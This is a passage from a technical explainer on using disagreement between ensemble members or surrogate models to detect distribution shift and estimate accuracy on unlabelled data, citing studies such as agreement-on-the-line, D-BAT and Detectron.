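This explanation also suggests averaging a score that works better than entropy. Xia and Bouganis tried "energy", which uses the size of a network's raw outputs before they are converted into probabilities. The average energy of the five networks accepted 43% of unfamiliar images across the nine sets, compared with 48% for one network's energy and 79% for mutual information.

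### A case where disagreement worked better

On weather data, mutual information was much better than entropy at recognising which data came from new climates, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.67. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues trained ten decision-tree models to predict the type of precipitation in tropical, dry and mild climates, then tested them on snowy and polar climates at a different time of year. The ensemble's accuracy fell from 68% to 47%.

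Entropy was probably less informative here because precipitation is hard to predict even in familiar climates, so the models were often unsure before the shift. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, by contrast, the networks classified most familiar images correctly and were rarely unsure about them.

Yet mutual information was slightly worse than entropy at identifying wrong forecasts, scoring 57.0 against 57.9 on a measure that rewards keeping good forecasts and discarding bad ones. Detecting a change in the data may therefore require a different score from deciding which outputs to reject.

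The balance between the two kinds of uncertainty varies between tasks, so adding them with equal weight is unlikely to be best for every task. *JUCAL* (2026) uses held-out data to adjust the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement separately. This can correct an ensemble whose members agree too much on familiar data, but when they agree completely, there is no disagreement to amplify.

### When every member learns the same shortcut

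Random starts give members different weights, but the members may still solve the task in the same way. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could learn the label from either half.

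The researchers trained four architectures: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They then shuffled one half of each image at a time so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, including their confidence, but shuffling the digits left the outputs unrelated to the label. All four architectures had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle.

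GoogLeNet could learn the vehicles, since it reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicle to use. But standard training tends to find the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is called simplicity bias. In a related experiment with numerical data, networks used a simple feature that gave only 95% accuracy and did not use more complex features that would have given 100%.

Suppose an ensemble trained on the paired images meets new data in which digits and vehicles appear together at random, and the correct answer is the vehicle. Every member still reads the digit. Each is right on half the images by luck, and they agree on almost all of them:

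| Digit and vehicle in the new data | Accuracy | Disagreement between digit-reading members |
|---|---|---|
| Paired as in training | About 100% | About 0% |
| Paired at random | About 50% | About 0% |
| Always paired the other way round | About 0% | About 0% |

The shift is large, but the members remain as confident as before because the digits are just as clear. Average entropy therefore doesn't reveal the shift either. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature in their datasets.

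In Malinin and colleagues' more hopeful account, each member of an ensemble relies on different misleading patterns, and averaging partly cancels their effects. This can happen when several patterns are about equally easy to learn. Shah and colleagues themselves suggest that real ensembles gain accuracy by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture. The effects don't cancel when one pattern is much simpler than the rest.

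The paired images are artificial, and real photographs rarely contain one feature that is so simple and reliable. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly synthetic data because "feature" is hard to define in general. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. How often a whole ensemble of large image classifiers depends on a single shortcut remains an empirical question.

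### How often networks fail on the same images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap of errors directly. For two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, they first calculated how often both would be right or both wrong if their errors were independent:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

They compared this with the observed share, c_obs, to get the error consistency:

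κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that the two classifiers are always right and wrong on the same images. The test images included outlines, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks were trained on ordinary photographs, so all of these test images were out-of-distribution.

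On outlines, the highest κ was 0.793, between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Those two networks have different depths and different patterns of connection. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, two people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50 and a person had only 0.068. To show what these values mean for a monitor, the table assumes that both members of each pair are right on 60% of images:

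| Pair | κ | Share of one's errors on which the other is also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 0.793 | 88% |
| Two people | 0.331 | 60% |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 | 44% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 40% |

κ is also about 0.65 for the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 that Fridman and colleagues compared on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues write that such high consistency may make ensembles of these networks less effective than one would like. But κ depends only on whether each answer is right, so two networks with a high κ can still trigger a warning by choosing different wrong categories, as ResNet-50 and VGG-16 often did.

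The low consistency with people suggests that a human reviewer can catch many errors that a second network would repeat. This advantage may be shrinking, because *LAION-C* (2025) measured higher consistency, from 0.15 to 0.45, between newer vision models and people. It used different images, however, which may explain part of the increase.

Some images are hard for everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 magnified skin images that every tested model misclassified. If all images were equally hard, we would expect between zero and three. Ambiguous images, biased training and shared data are possible causes. If an image doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis, adding another image model won't help, but a biopsy might.

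Shared errors can also survive another common check, altering the image slightly to see whether the answer changes. In one group of tests in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), a model kept its wrong answer after the alteration 61% of the time when most models from other families shared it, and 27% of the time when few did. In a second group, the rates were 19% and 6%. The comparison does not control for confidence, so agreement may not be what makes the errors stable. Even so, adding this check to a disagreement score is not a reliable way to catch the errors that disagreement misses.

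Outside vision, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found the same problem in networks that process linked items, such as sensors on connected roads. Under covariate shift, errors grew but the ensemble members still agreed. The ensemble improved the quality of the predicted probabilities by less than 3%, because independent training produced nearly the same function each time.

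### Confidence far from the data and altered images

A network's confidence can even grow as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in 2019 for networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where the category scores change in proportion to the multiplier. The gap between the top two scores then almost always keeps growing.

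With two categories, the confidence depends on this gap g:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence. If the input moves far enough for the gap to reach 10, confidence rises to 99.995%, although the network has learned nothing about such inputs. Two members may then disagree with high confidence, which mutual information would detect. If they both confidently make the same prediction, no score based on their probabilities would show that the input is unfamiliar.

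Pixel values have a maximum, so real photographs can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. This is one reason the theorem doesn't contradict Xia and Bouganis, whose networks were usually less confident on unfamiliar photographs. But the theorem does show that distance from the training data doesn't always produce uncertainty.

Deliberately altered images are another source of shared error. A small alteration made to mislead one model often misleads others. One explanation, from Shah and colleagues' experiments, is that disturbing a simple feature affects every model that depends on it.

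A disagreement monitor misses an attack when both models give the same wrong answer. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues found in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) that altered images tend to cause the same mistake in both models, but that different mistakes also occur, even between similar models. Comparing outputs can therefore expose some attacks, but it is not a dependable defence on its own, because an attacker who misleads the main model may well mislead the surrogate in the same way.

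### Training members to use different features

If ordinary training leads every ensemble member to the same feature, one remedy is to train the members to disagree. They still learn to match the labels on the training data, but the loss also encourages them to disagree on unlabelled images from the new distribution. Other researchers train surrogates to disagree as a statistical test for harmful shift, whereas this method aims to produce a better set of predictors.

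Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues introduced one such method, D-BAT, in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). It trains the networks one after another. For a yes/no task, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "yes" that the first and second networks give to an unlabelled image. The second network's loss on that image is

−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If both assign "yes" a probability of 90%, the probability of different answers is 0.18 and the loss is 1.7. If the second model assigns "yes" only 10%, the probability of different answers rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.2.

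The paired digits and vehicles show why this can work. Suppose the first network classifies by the digit, and the unlabelled images combine digits and vehicles at random. On half of them, the pairing matches training, so the second network must give the usual answer to keep its training error low. On the other half, the digit and the vehicle conflict, and the second network can reduce its loss by classifying by the vehicle.

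Before this training, two digit-reading networks would both misclassify the same half of the new images and never disagree. Afterwards, they would disagree on nearly every image where the first network gets the wrong answer by relying on the digit. If the second network correctly classified the vehicle in 95% of those images, the disagreement would flag 95% of the first network's errors.

Pagliardini and colleagues report that D-BAT reduced reliance on shortcuts and improved both performance on new data and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Lee, Yao and Finn introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). DivDis trains several output modules together and makes their predictions on unlabelled new data as statistically independent as possible. It then chooses the best module using a small amount of extra information, such as a few labels. In image and language tasks where several features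 fitted the training data, DivDis found predictors that relied on the more robust features.

An engineer may not have any unlabelled images from the shift that will eventually occur. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) makes substitutes by blurring the training images. The paper first tests several kinds of corruption on five independently trained networks to see which make them disagree. It uses blur rather than random noise, which also caused uncertainty but could distort the images too severely. The blurred images don't need to resemble the future data, but members that disagree on them may not disagree on images from a new camera or hospital.

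A surrogate trained on much broader data is another way to avoid a shared shortcut. *Great Models Think Alike* (Deng, Xiong and Hooi, 2023) compared a classifier with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The method finds the training images that each model represents as most similar to a new image and measures how well the two lists match, so CLIP does not have to learn the classifier's categories. Accuracy was higher when the lists matched better, and adding this score to the classifier's own confidence improved error detection on both familiar and shifted images. Surrogates trained on larger datasets generally helped more. CLIP may still share some of the classifier's errors, but it is less likely to depend on a coincidence found only in the classifier's training set.

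Training for disagreement assumes that several different features fit the training data and that at least one of them still predicts the label after the shift. If only one feature predicts the label, the second network can differ on new images only by giving worse answers, and its disagreement produces false alarms. If two shortcuts fit equally well, each network may learn one of them, and neither may use the feature that still works after the shift. Distinguishing these cases requires labelled examples from the new distribution, not just unlabelled images. D-BAT and DivDis both reduce the number of labelled examples needed.

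## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data from the rate of agreement

The scores in the earlier cases mostly apply to one input at a time. An engineer may also want to estimate how often the main model is wrong across a whole batch, such as a month of scans from a new hospital, before anyone has labelled it. On its own, the disagreement rate only loosely bounds the error rate, because two models that are each wrong on a fraction ε of the batch can disagree on any fraction of it from 0 to 2ε.

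In practice, the rate is often near the middle of that range. Fridman and colleagues' two image classifiers disagreed on 23.3% of photographs, and ResNet-50 was wrong on 25.2%. Using the disagreement rate to estimate ResNet-50's error rate would have given a figure only 1.9 percentage points too low.

### Two training runs disagree about as often as one is wrong

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate data disagree about as often as each one is wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar match in many pairs of networks with the same design. Pairs trained on the same data disagreed only slightly less than pairs trained on separate data, although one would expect them to disagree much less. The table shows their averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small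 photographs.

| What differs between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The disagreement rate matched the error most closely when the networks were trained on separate data. When they shared training data, it was about three percentage points too low. It also tracked small changes in error as the networks' width, depth or batch size varied.

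On a yes/no task, the match requires a particular amount of shared error. For two networks with the same error rate ε,

disagreement rate = 2 × (ε − share of inputs on which both are wrong)

The disagreement rate equals the error rate ε only if both networks are wrong on ε/2 of the inputs, so that each repeats half of the other's errors. At an error rate of 10%, both would have to be wrong on 5% of inputs, whereas independent errors would coincide on 1%. It isn't obvious why random variation in training should produce exactly that much overlap.

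### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the networks' votes are calibrated. Suppose we train a very large number of networks that differ only in their randomness. Their votes are calibrated if, among all the inputs on which 80% of the networks answer A, A is correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

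Take the inputs of a yes/no task on which 80% of the networks answer A and 20% answer B. Two networks picked at random disagree when one answers A and the other B:

expected disagreement = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

A is correct on 80% of these inputs, where a randomly picked network is wrong with probability 0.2. B is correct on the other 20%, where the network is wrong with probability 0.8:

expected error = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

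The sums are the same because, among inputs with the same vote share, the correct answer is A exactly as often as a network's vote is A. A network therefore disagrees with the label as often as it disagrees with another network. This holds for every vote share, so it holds for the whole batch.

Now suppose that after a shift the networks still vote 80 to 20, but A is correct on only half of these inputs. Disagreement stays at 32%, since it depends only on the votes. The expected error rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%. In general, if a share q of the networks answers A and A is correct on a share a of the inputs,

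error rate − disagreement rate = (q − a)(2q − 1)

When A is the majority answer, the first factor measures how overconfident the votes are, and the second measures how lopsided they are. The disagreement rate is therefore most misleading when nearly all the networks give the same answer and that answer is often wrong, as with the digit-reading networks in the previous section.

The equality holds only for averages and doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. In the calibrated example, every input has an expected disagreement of 32%, but a network's chance of error is 20% on most inputs and 80% on the rest, and the votes alone don't show which group an input is in. Nakkiran and Bansal found a similar pattern in real networks. Disagreement was higher than error on a significant fraction of inputs and lower on another, and the differences cancelled out over the batch.

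The proof also doesn't explain why a single pair of networks usually gave a close estimate of accuracy in the experiments. The proof concerns the average over many training runs, and the votes of just two networks are poorly calibrated.

Jiang and colleagues ran a first test under distribution shift with photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

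### Checking the calibration requires labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the argument is circular. The disagreement rate is a sound estimate if the votes are calibrated on the new data, but measuring their calibration requires labels for the new data, and anyone with those labels can measure the error rate directly. Without labels, an engineer could not use a calibration check to learn in advance that sketches to photographs would be an exception. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat about calibration to the final version of their paper after reading Kirsch and Gal's preprint.

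The assumption that calibration on familiar data carries over to shifted data is weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an operator most needs a good estimate. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, comparing their calibration on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten categories. On both sets, calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was markedly worse overall on CINIC-10.

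Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict. A single network can also produce a disagreement rate, by drawing two answers at random from its probabilities for each input and counting how often they differ. The proof therefore doesn't depend on having several models, but they help in practice because deep ensembles tend to be better calibrated than single networks.

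More encouragingly, they also found that as inputs with more disagreement entered the test, the error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, apart from a constant offset, even while calibration deteriorated. Calibration doesn't explain this pattern. The pattern suggests that the disagreement rate could still be useful after a correction.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* how to make such a correction without labels from the new data. Miller and colleagues had earlier plotted many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line, but plotting them requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues instead plotted the agreement rates (1 minus the disagreement rate) of pairs of networks. Whenever the accuracies lay on a line, the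 agreement rates did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

The fit is better after a probit transform, which replaces each rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that fraction of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the errors.

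The simpler of their two methods has four steps:

1. Collect several networks trained for the task and measure each one's accuracy on labelled familiar data.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
3. Apply the probit transform to these agreement rates and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each network's accuracy:

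probit(accuracy after the shift) = a × probit(accuracy before) + b

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. If a network is 95% accurate on clear images, the probit of its accuracy is 1.645. The line then gives a probit of 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19 on foggy images, which converts to an accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

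The second method, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular network agrees with the others after the shift. For every pair,

average probit accuracy after = probit agreement after + a × (average probit accuracy before − probit agreement before)

Each pair of networks gives one equation, and three or more networks give enough equations to solve for every network's accuracy. The next table shows the average error of these estimates in percentage points. The last column shows the error of a competing method, which counts how many of the main model's outputs pass a confidence threshold set on familiar data.

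| Shifted data | ALine-D | Raw agreement rate | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet | 2.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 1.3 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 5.5 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
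| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 5.0 | 7.4 | 12.1 |

Without the correction, the agreement rate gave much worse estimates in most rows. Estimates from the main model's own confidence were nearly as good as the corrected ones on the first four shifts, and better on ImageNetV2. Baek and colleagues found that the confidence method was generally inaccurate for networks that performed badly after the shift, while ALine-D worked about equally well for good and bad networks.

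An operator with one main model can estimate its accuracy without training dozens of others. Baek and colleagues saved a single network's predictions at intervals during training and used these checkpoints as the collection of models. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points for CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 for ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks.

Researchers have observed that the two lines match in trained networks, but nobody has fully explained why, and the match is not guaranteed in general. Baek and colleagues found that the lines did not match for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other types of model. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) studies random features models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and proves that the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts.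 Whether disagreement falls on a line at all depends on the type of disagreement and on training choices such as regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions.

### Shifts on which the line fails

In Baek and colleagues' main tests, the method failed only on the tissue and wildlife images. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 when every point lies on the line. For the tissue images it was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, and for the wildlife photographs it was 0.74 and 0.42. Because the agreement points were scattered too, an engineer could have seen without labels that the estimate was doubtful, a check that few label-free methods offer.

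*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found more failures. It applied ten label-free methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, and measured how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy. The agreement method reached a rank correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the datasets, one more than the next best method. Its correlation was 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but −0.64 on the tissue images and −0.53 on a set of chest X-rays, which means that the models it rated higher in those two sets tended to be less accurate.

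Yu and colleagues attribute many of the worst results to spurious correlations. In one collection of portraits, most of the blond people in the training data were women, and the test used blond men. Networks that had learned to associate blond hair with women classified these men as not blond, with high confidence. The paired digits and vehicles showed the same problem with artificial images. When the researchers tested single categories without a strong spurious correlation, the failures disappeared. Their ranking includes every dataset, whether or not the agreement rates formed a line, so checking for a line might have ruled out some of the bad estimates.

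### Pretrained models need a particular kind of diversity

Many models now start from one large pretrained model, which engineers adapt to a task with a little extra training. Copies adapted this way may stay so similar that their agreement falls less than their accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ. The table gives the average percentage error of ALine-D's estimates. For the corrupted images, the copies share a frozen version of CLIP, an image-and-text model, and only their final layer is trained. For the text tasks, the copies are fully retrained language models.

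| What differs between copies | Corrupted images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Logical relation of two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Random tenth of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only randomizing the final layer's starting weights reliably made the two lines match. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, separate training data had given the best results, but those networks were trained from scratch and tested without distribution shift. The results probably differ because light training leaves some weights almost unchanged, like w₂ in the earlier two-input example. Copies that start with the same values for those weights then keep similar values, however much their training data differ.

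This experiment also shows that the straight-line check, which can detect scattered points, can't detect errors that all the CLIP copies share. When only the order or selection of the copies' data varied, their agreement rates still fell close to a line. But the line was too near the diagonal, where agreement after the shift equals agreement before it, because the copies kept agreeing while their accuracy dropped. An engineer would have seen a good fit and concluded that the model had lost little accuracy.

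Using several different pretrained models is another option. Language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, each trained further on the same task, had closely matching agreement and accuracy lines. On four question-answering shifts, ALine-D's percentage errors were 1.6% to 6.3%, compared with 23% to 27% for the raw agreement rate. The comparison left out datasets where the agreement rates fitted a line poorly. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models used without further training, and the study did not test long written answers.

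### Comparing whole probability distributions

An agreement rate counts only top answers and ignores how confident the models are. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, replaced it with measures of the distance between two models' probabilities. One is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

h(p, p′) = √( ½ Σ (√p_c − √p′_c)² ), summed over the categories c

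Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 99% and another gives it 60%, with "dog" as the only alternative. Both answer "cat", so they count as agreeing, but the Hellinger distance between their predictions is 0.41. If the two models give "cat" 51% and 49%, they count as disagreeing, although the distance is only 0.01.

Schirmer and colleagues tested 19 networks on corrupted CIFAR images. On 22 corruptions with a close linear fit for every measure, the Hellinger distance gave the smallest percentage error in 17. Most of these were mild corruptions, on which comparing top answers already worked well. Over all the corruptions of CIFAR-10, including those with a poor fit, comparing top answers had the lower median error, 8.1% against 10.2%. Schirmer and colleagues also define the error rate differently for each measure. For the Hellinger distance, the error rate is the average distance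 between a network's probabilities and the correct label, so a good estimate of it is not necessarily a good estimate of how many answers are wrong.

Perhaps their most useful finding is that the more poorly calibrated the networks were on a corruption, the less closely any of the measures, including top answers, followed a line. ALine-D doesn't calculate calibration but still seems to depend on it, so a weaker form of Kirsch and Gal's objection applies here too.

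### An outside model as the reference

If networks trained on the same data share too many errors, a surrogate with much broader training might give a better estimate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CLIP on 18 shifted test sets. The method first rescales CLIP's probabilities to be about as confident as the main model's. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores how well the main model's output matches the average. The estimated error rate is the share of inputs that score below a threshold, which the researchers set to give the right error rate on labelled familiar data.

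| Estimate based on | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two training runs | 14.9 |
| Disagreement between the main model and CLIP | 10.3 |
| The main model's confidence, with a threshold | 8.5 |
| The new method with random probabilities instead of CLIP's | 8.1 |
| The new method with CLIP | 6.5 |

Disagreement between two training runs was the least accurate method that Li and colleagues compared. Replacing the second run with CLIP cut the error by almost a third, which supports using an outside surrogate. But their new method did fairly well even when random numbers replaced CLIP's output, so much of its advantage over plain disagreement probably comes from the threshold and the main model's own confidence. They found that the method works less well on tasks where CLIP generalises poorly. They did not compare it with ALine-D.

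With several models and no labels, the majority answer can serve as the reference. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes four commercial models that read the direction of symbols on eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the majority correlated with accuracy at 0.998. One Gemini mode, for example, agreed with the majority on 44.2% of symbols and was correct on 43.0%. Agreement tracked accuracy because the majority was usually correct. This was partly luck on one chart, where every symbol pointed right and the models tended to answer "right" regardless. Had those symbols pointed left, the same tendency could have produced high agreement and low accuracy.

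This method also has trouble when categories become more or less common, as the brain-bleed monitors did. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) uses agreement to choose among pretrained models for classifying white blood cells in images taken under new conditions. When each cell type was equally common, agreement was a better guide to choosing a model than accuracy on the original images. The study did not test agreement with the uneven mix of cells found in clinics. Another label-free score, the average entropy of a model's predictions, failed consistently when the mix was uneven.

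Some researchers train surrogates to disagree as much as possible, which gives a cautious bound on the error rate. Labelling a small random sample of the new data is a more direct safeguard. If the true error rate is about 20%, a sample of 400 labels estimates it with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or two percentage points. That is about as precise as ALine-D on the shifts where ALine-D works, and it requires no assumption about how the models' errors overlap. Agreement is most useful when labels arrive late or cost too much to collect for every new batch. A falling agreement rate can then help an engineer decide when to pay for labels.

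## Surrogates trained to disagree as a test for harmful shift

Agreement between ordinary models can stay high after a shift because training led them all to the same solution. Some researchers therefore train a surrogate to match the main model on familiar data and to differ from it as much as possible on the new data. If the surrogate can differ widely, the training data does not determine the answers there, and the main model's answers are partly guesses. If it can't, any model of that type that fits the familiar data must give much the same answers on the new data.

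In the earlier two-input example, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the members of an ordinary ensemble differ only because they keep their random starting values of w₂. Training a surrogate to disagree, by contrast, changes w₂ as much as needed to change the answers on new inputs. This doesn't affect the answers on familiar inputs, where x₂ is zero. If x₂ is also zero in the new data, changing w₂ has no effect there either, so the surrogate could disagree only by changing w₁, which would worsen its fit to the familiar data.

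D-BAT and DivDis use similar training to find better predictors. The methods below use the surrogate only to measure how far it can differ.

### Harmful and harmless covariate shift

Not every shift lowers accuracy. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. The network did almost equally well at every angle tested from −5 to 85 degrees, including angles absent from training. An alarm at 30 degrees would correctly signal a shift, but it would be useless to an operator because the network still works almost as well there.

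They call a covariate shift harmful if it may weaken the main model's performance. Their formal definition needs no labels for the new data. A shift is harmful for a given type of model if some set of models of that type all do well on the familiar data but are more likely to disagree with one another on the new data. This disagreement indicates a risk of error, not a certain one, since the main model may be the one that is right.

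### How Detectron trains its surrogates

Ginsberg and colleagues' test, Detectron, builds on a theoretical method for yes/no tasks that searches for models with the same answers on training data and different answers on new data. Detectron's surrogates start from the main model's weights where the model is a neural network, and they continue training with two goals. On familiar examples, they learn the correct labels with the usual loss. On new inputs, they learn to avoid the main model's answer. With N categories and a surrogate that gives category c the probability q_c,

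loss on a new input = −(1/(N − 1)) Σ log q_c, summed over every category except the main model's answer

Suppose the main model answers "cat" and the other categories are "dog" and "fox". A surrogate's loss is 3.0 if it gives "cat" 90% and the others 5% each, but only 0.8 if it gives "cat" 10% and the others 45% each. Reversing the sign of the usual loss would also lower the probability of "cat", but that loss has no lower limit, which makes training unstable.

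The total loss is the sum over the familiar examples plus λ times the sum over the n new inputs, with

λ = 1/(n + 1)

Setting λ to 1/(n + 1) should ensure that disagreement is never worth an extra mistake on the familiar data. If each correct familiar example earns 1 point and each disagreement on a new input earns λ, disagreeing on all n new inputs earns n/(n + 1), slightly less than one correct familiar example. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out familiar data falls by more than five percentage points.

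Detectron trains up to five surrogates, one after another. Each one's training focuses on the new inputs where all the earlier surrogates still agree with the main model. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one surrogate disagrees with the main model. In the experiments, the main model's accuracy on the undisputed inputs rose as surrogates were added, so the inputs that were easiest to dispute tended to be ones it got wrong.

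### Calibrating the alarm on familiar data

A flexible network can eventually learn to disagree on any small batch, even a familiar one, by memorising it. A high disagreement rate therefore means little on its own. Detectron compares it with the rate that the same training reaches on familiar data:

1. Draw a batch of familiar inputs that the main model did not train on, equal in size to the new batch.
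2. Train surrogates to disagree on it and record the disagreement rate.
3. Repeat this 100 times and find the rate that only 5% of the familiar batches exceed.
4. Train surrogates on the new batch in the same way and raise an alarm if their rate is higher than that threshold.

If the surrogates are trained for too long, they disagree with the main model on 100% of both familiar and new data, and the test can no longer detect a shift. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when the surrogates disagree with the main model on about half of a familiar batch.

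"A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift" tested Detectron on three shifts that were known to be harmful. Accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on the newly collected CIFAR-10.1. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, it fell from 93% to 81% when the images came from another hospital. The third dataset, UCI Heart Disease, contains nine measurements per patient. American and Hungarian patients were the familiar data, while the new data came from Swiss patients and patients at a Californian veterans' hospital. The AUROC for ranking sick patients above healthy ones fell from 0.88 on the familiar data to 0.70 on the new data.

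The table shows the share of shifted batches that each test flagged, with the false-alarm rate set to 5%. The entropy version of Detectron averages the probabilities of the main model and the surrogates, then compares the entropy of that average on the new and familiar batches.

| Batches flagged with 10 / 20 / 50 inputs | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | UCI Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74% | 10 / 11 / 13% | 2 / 0 / 32% |
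| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68% | 14 / 26 / 82% | 13 / 32 / 64% |
| Classifier trained to tell new data from old | 3 / 4 / 4% | 11 / 59 / 59% | 15 / 51 / 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83% | 97 / 100 / 96% | 24 / 57 / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92% | 97 / 100 / 100% | 45 / 88 / 100% |

Training for disagreement made the largest difference on the tissue images. Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble flagged batches at barely more than the false-alarm rate, while Detectron flagged nearly all of them using ten images per batch. Agreement-on-the-line failed on images from the same collection, but it estimates accuracy, which is harder than detecting a shift.

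These results show that Detectron is sensitive, but not that it ignores harmless shifts, because all three shifts lowered performance. The 5% limit applies only to data that haven't shifted, and the theorem behind the test shows that enough extra disagreement implies a covariate shift, not a drop in accuracy. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities received photographs of people with darker skin. They warn that such alarms could lead an operator to withhold a model from a group instead of collecting better data about its members.

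### A bound on the error after the shift

An alarm does not tell an operator how inaccurate the model may have become. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a surrogate trained to disagree to put an upper limit on the error rate. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two labellings of the same inputs, h and g, as

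Δ(h, g) = disagreement rate on the new data − disagreement rate on the familiar data

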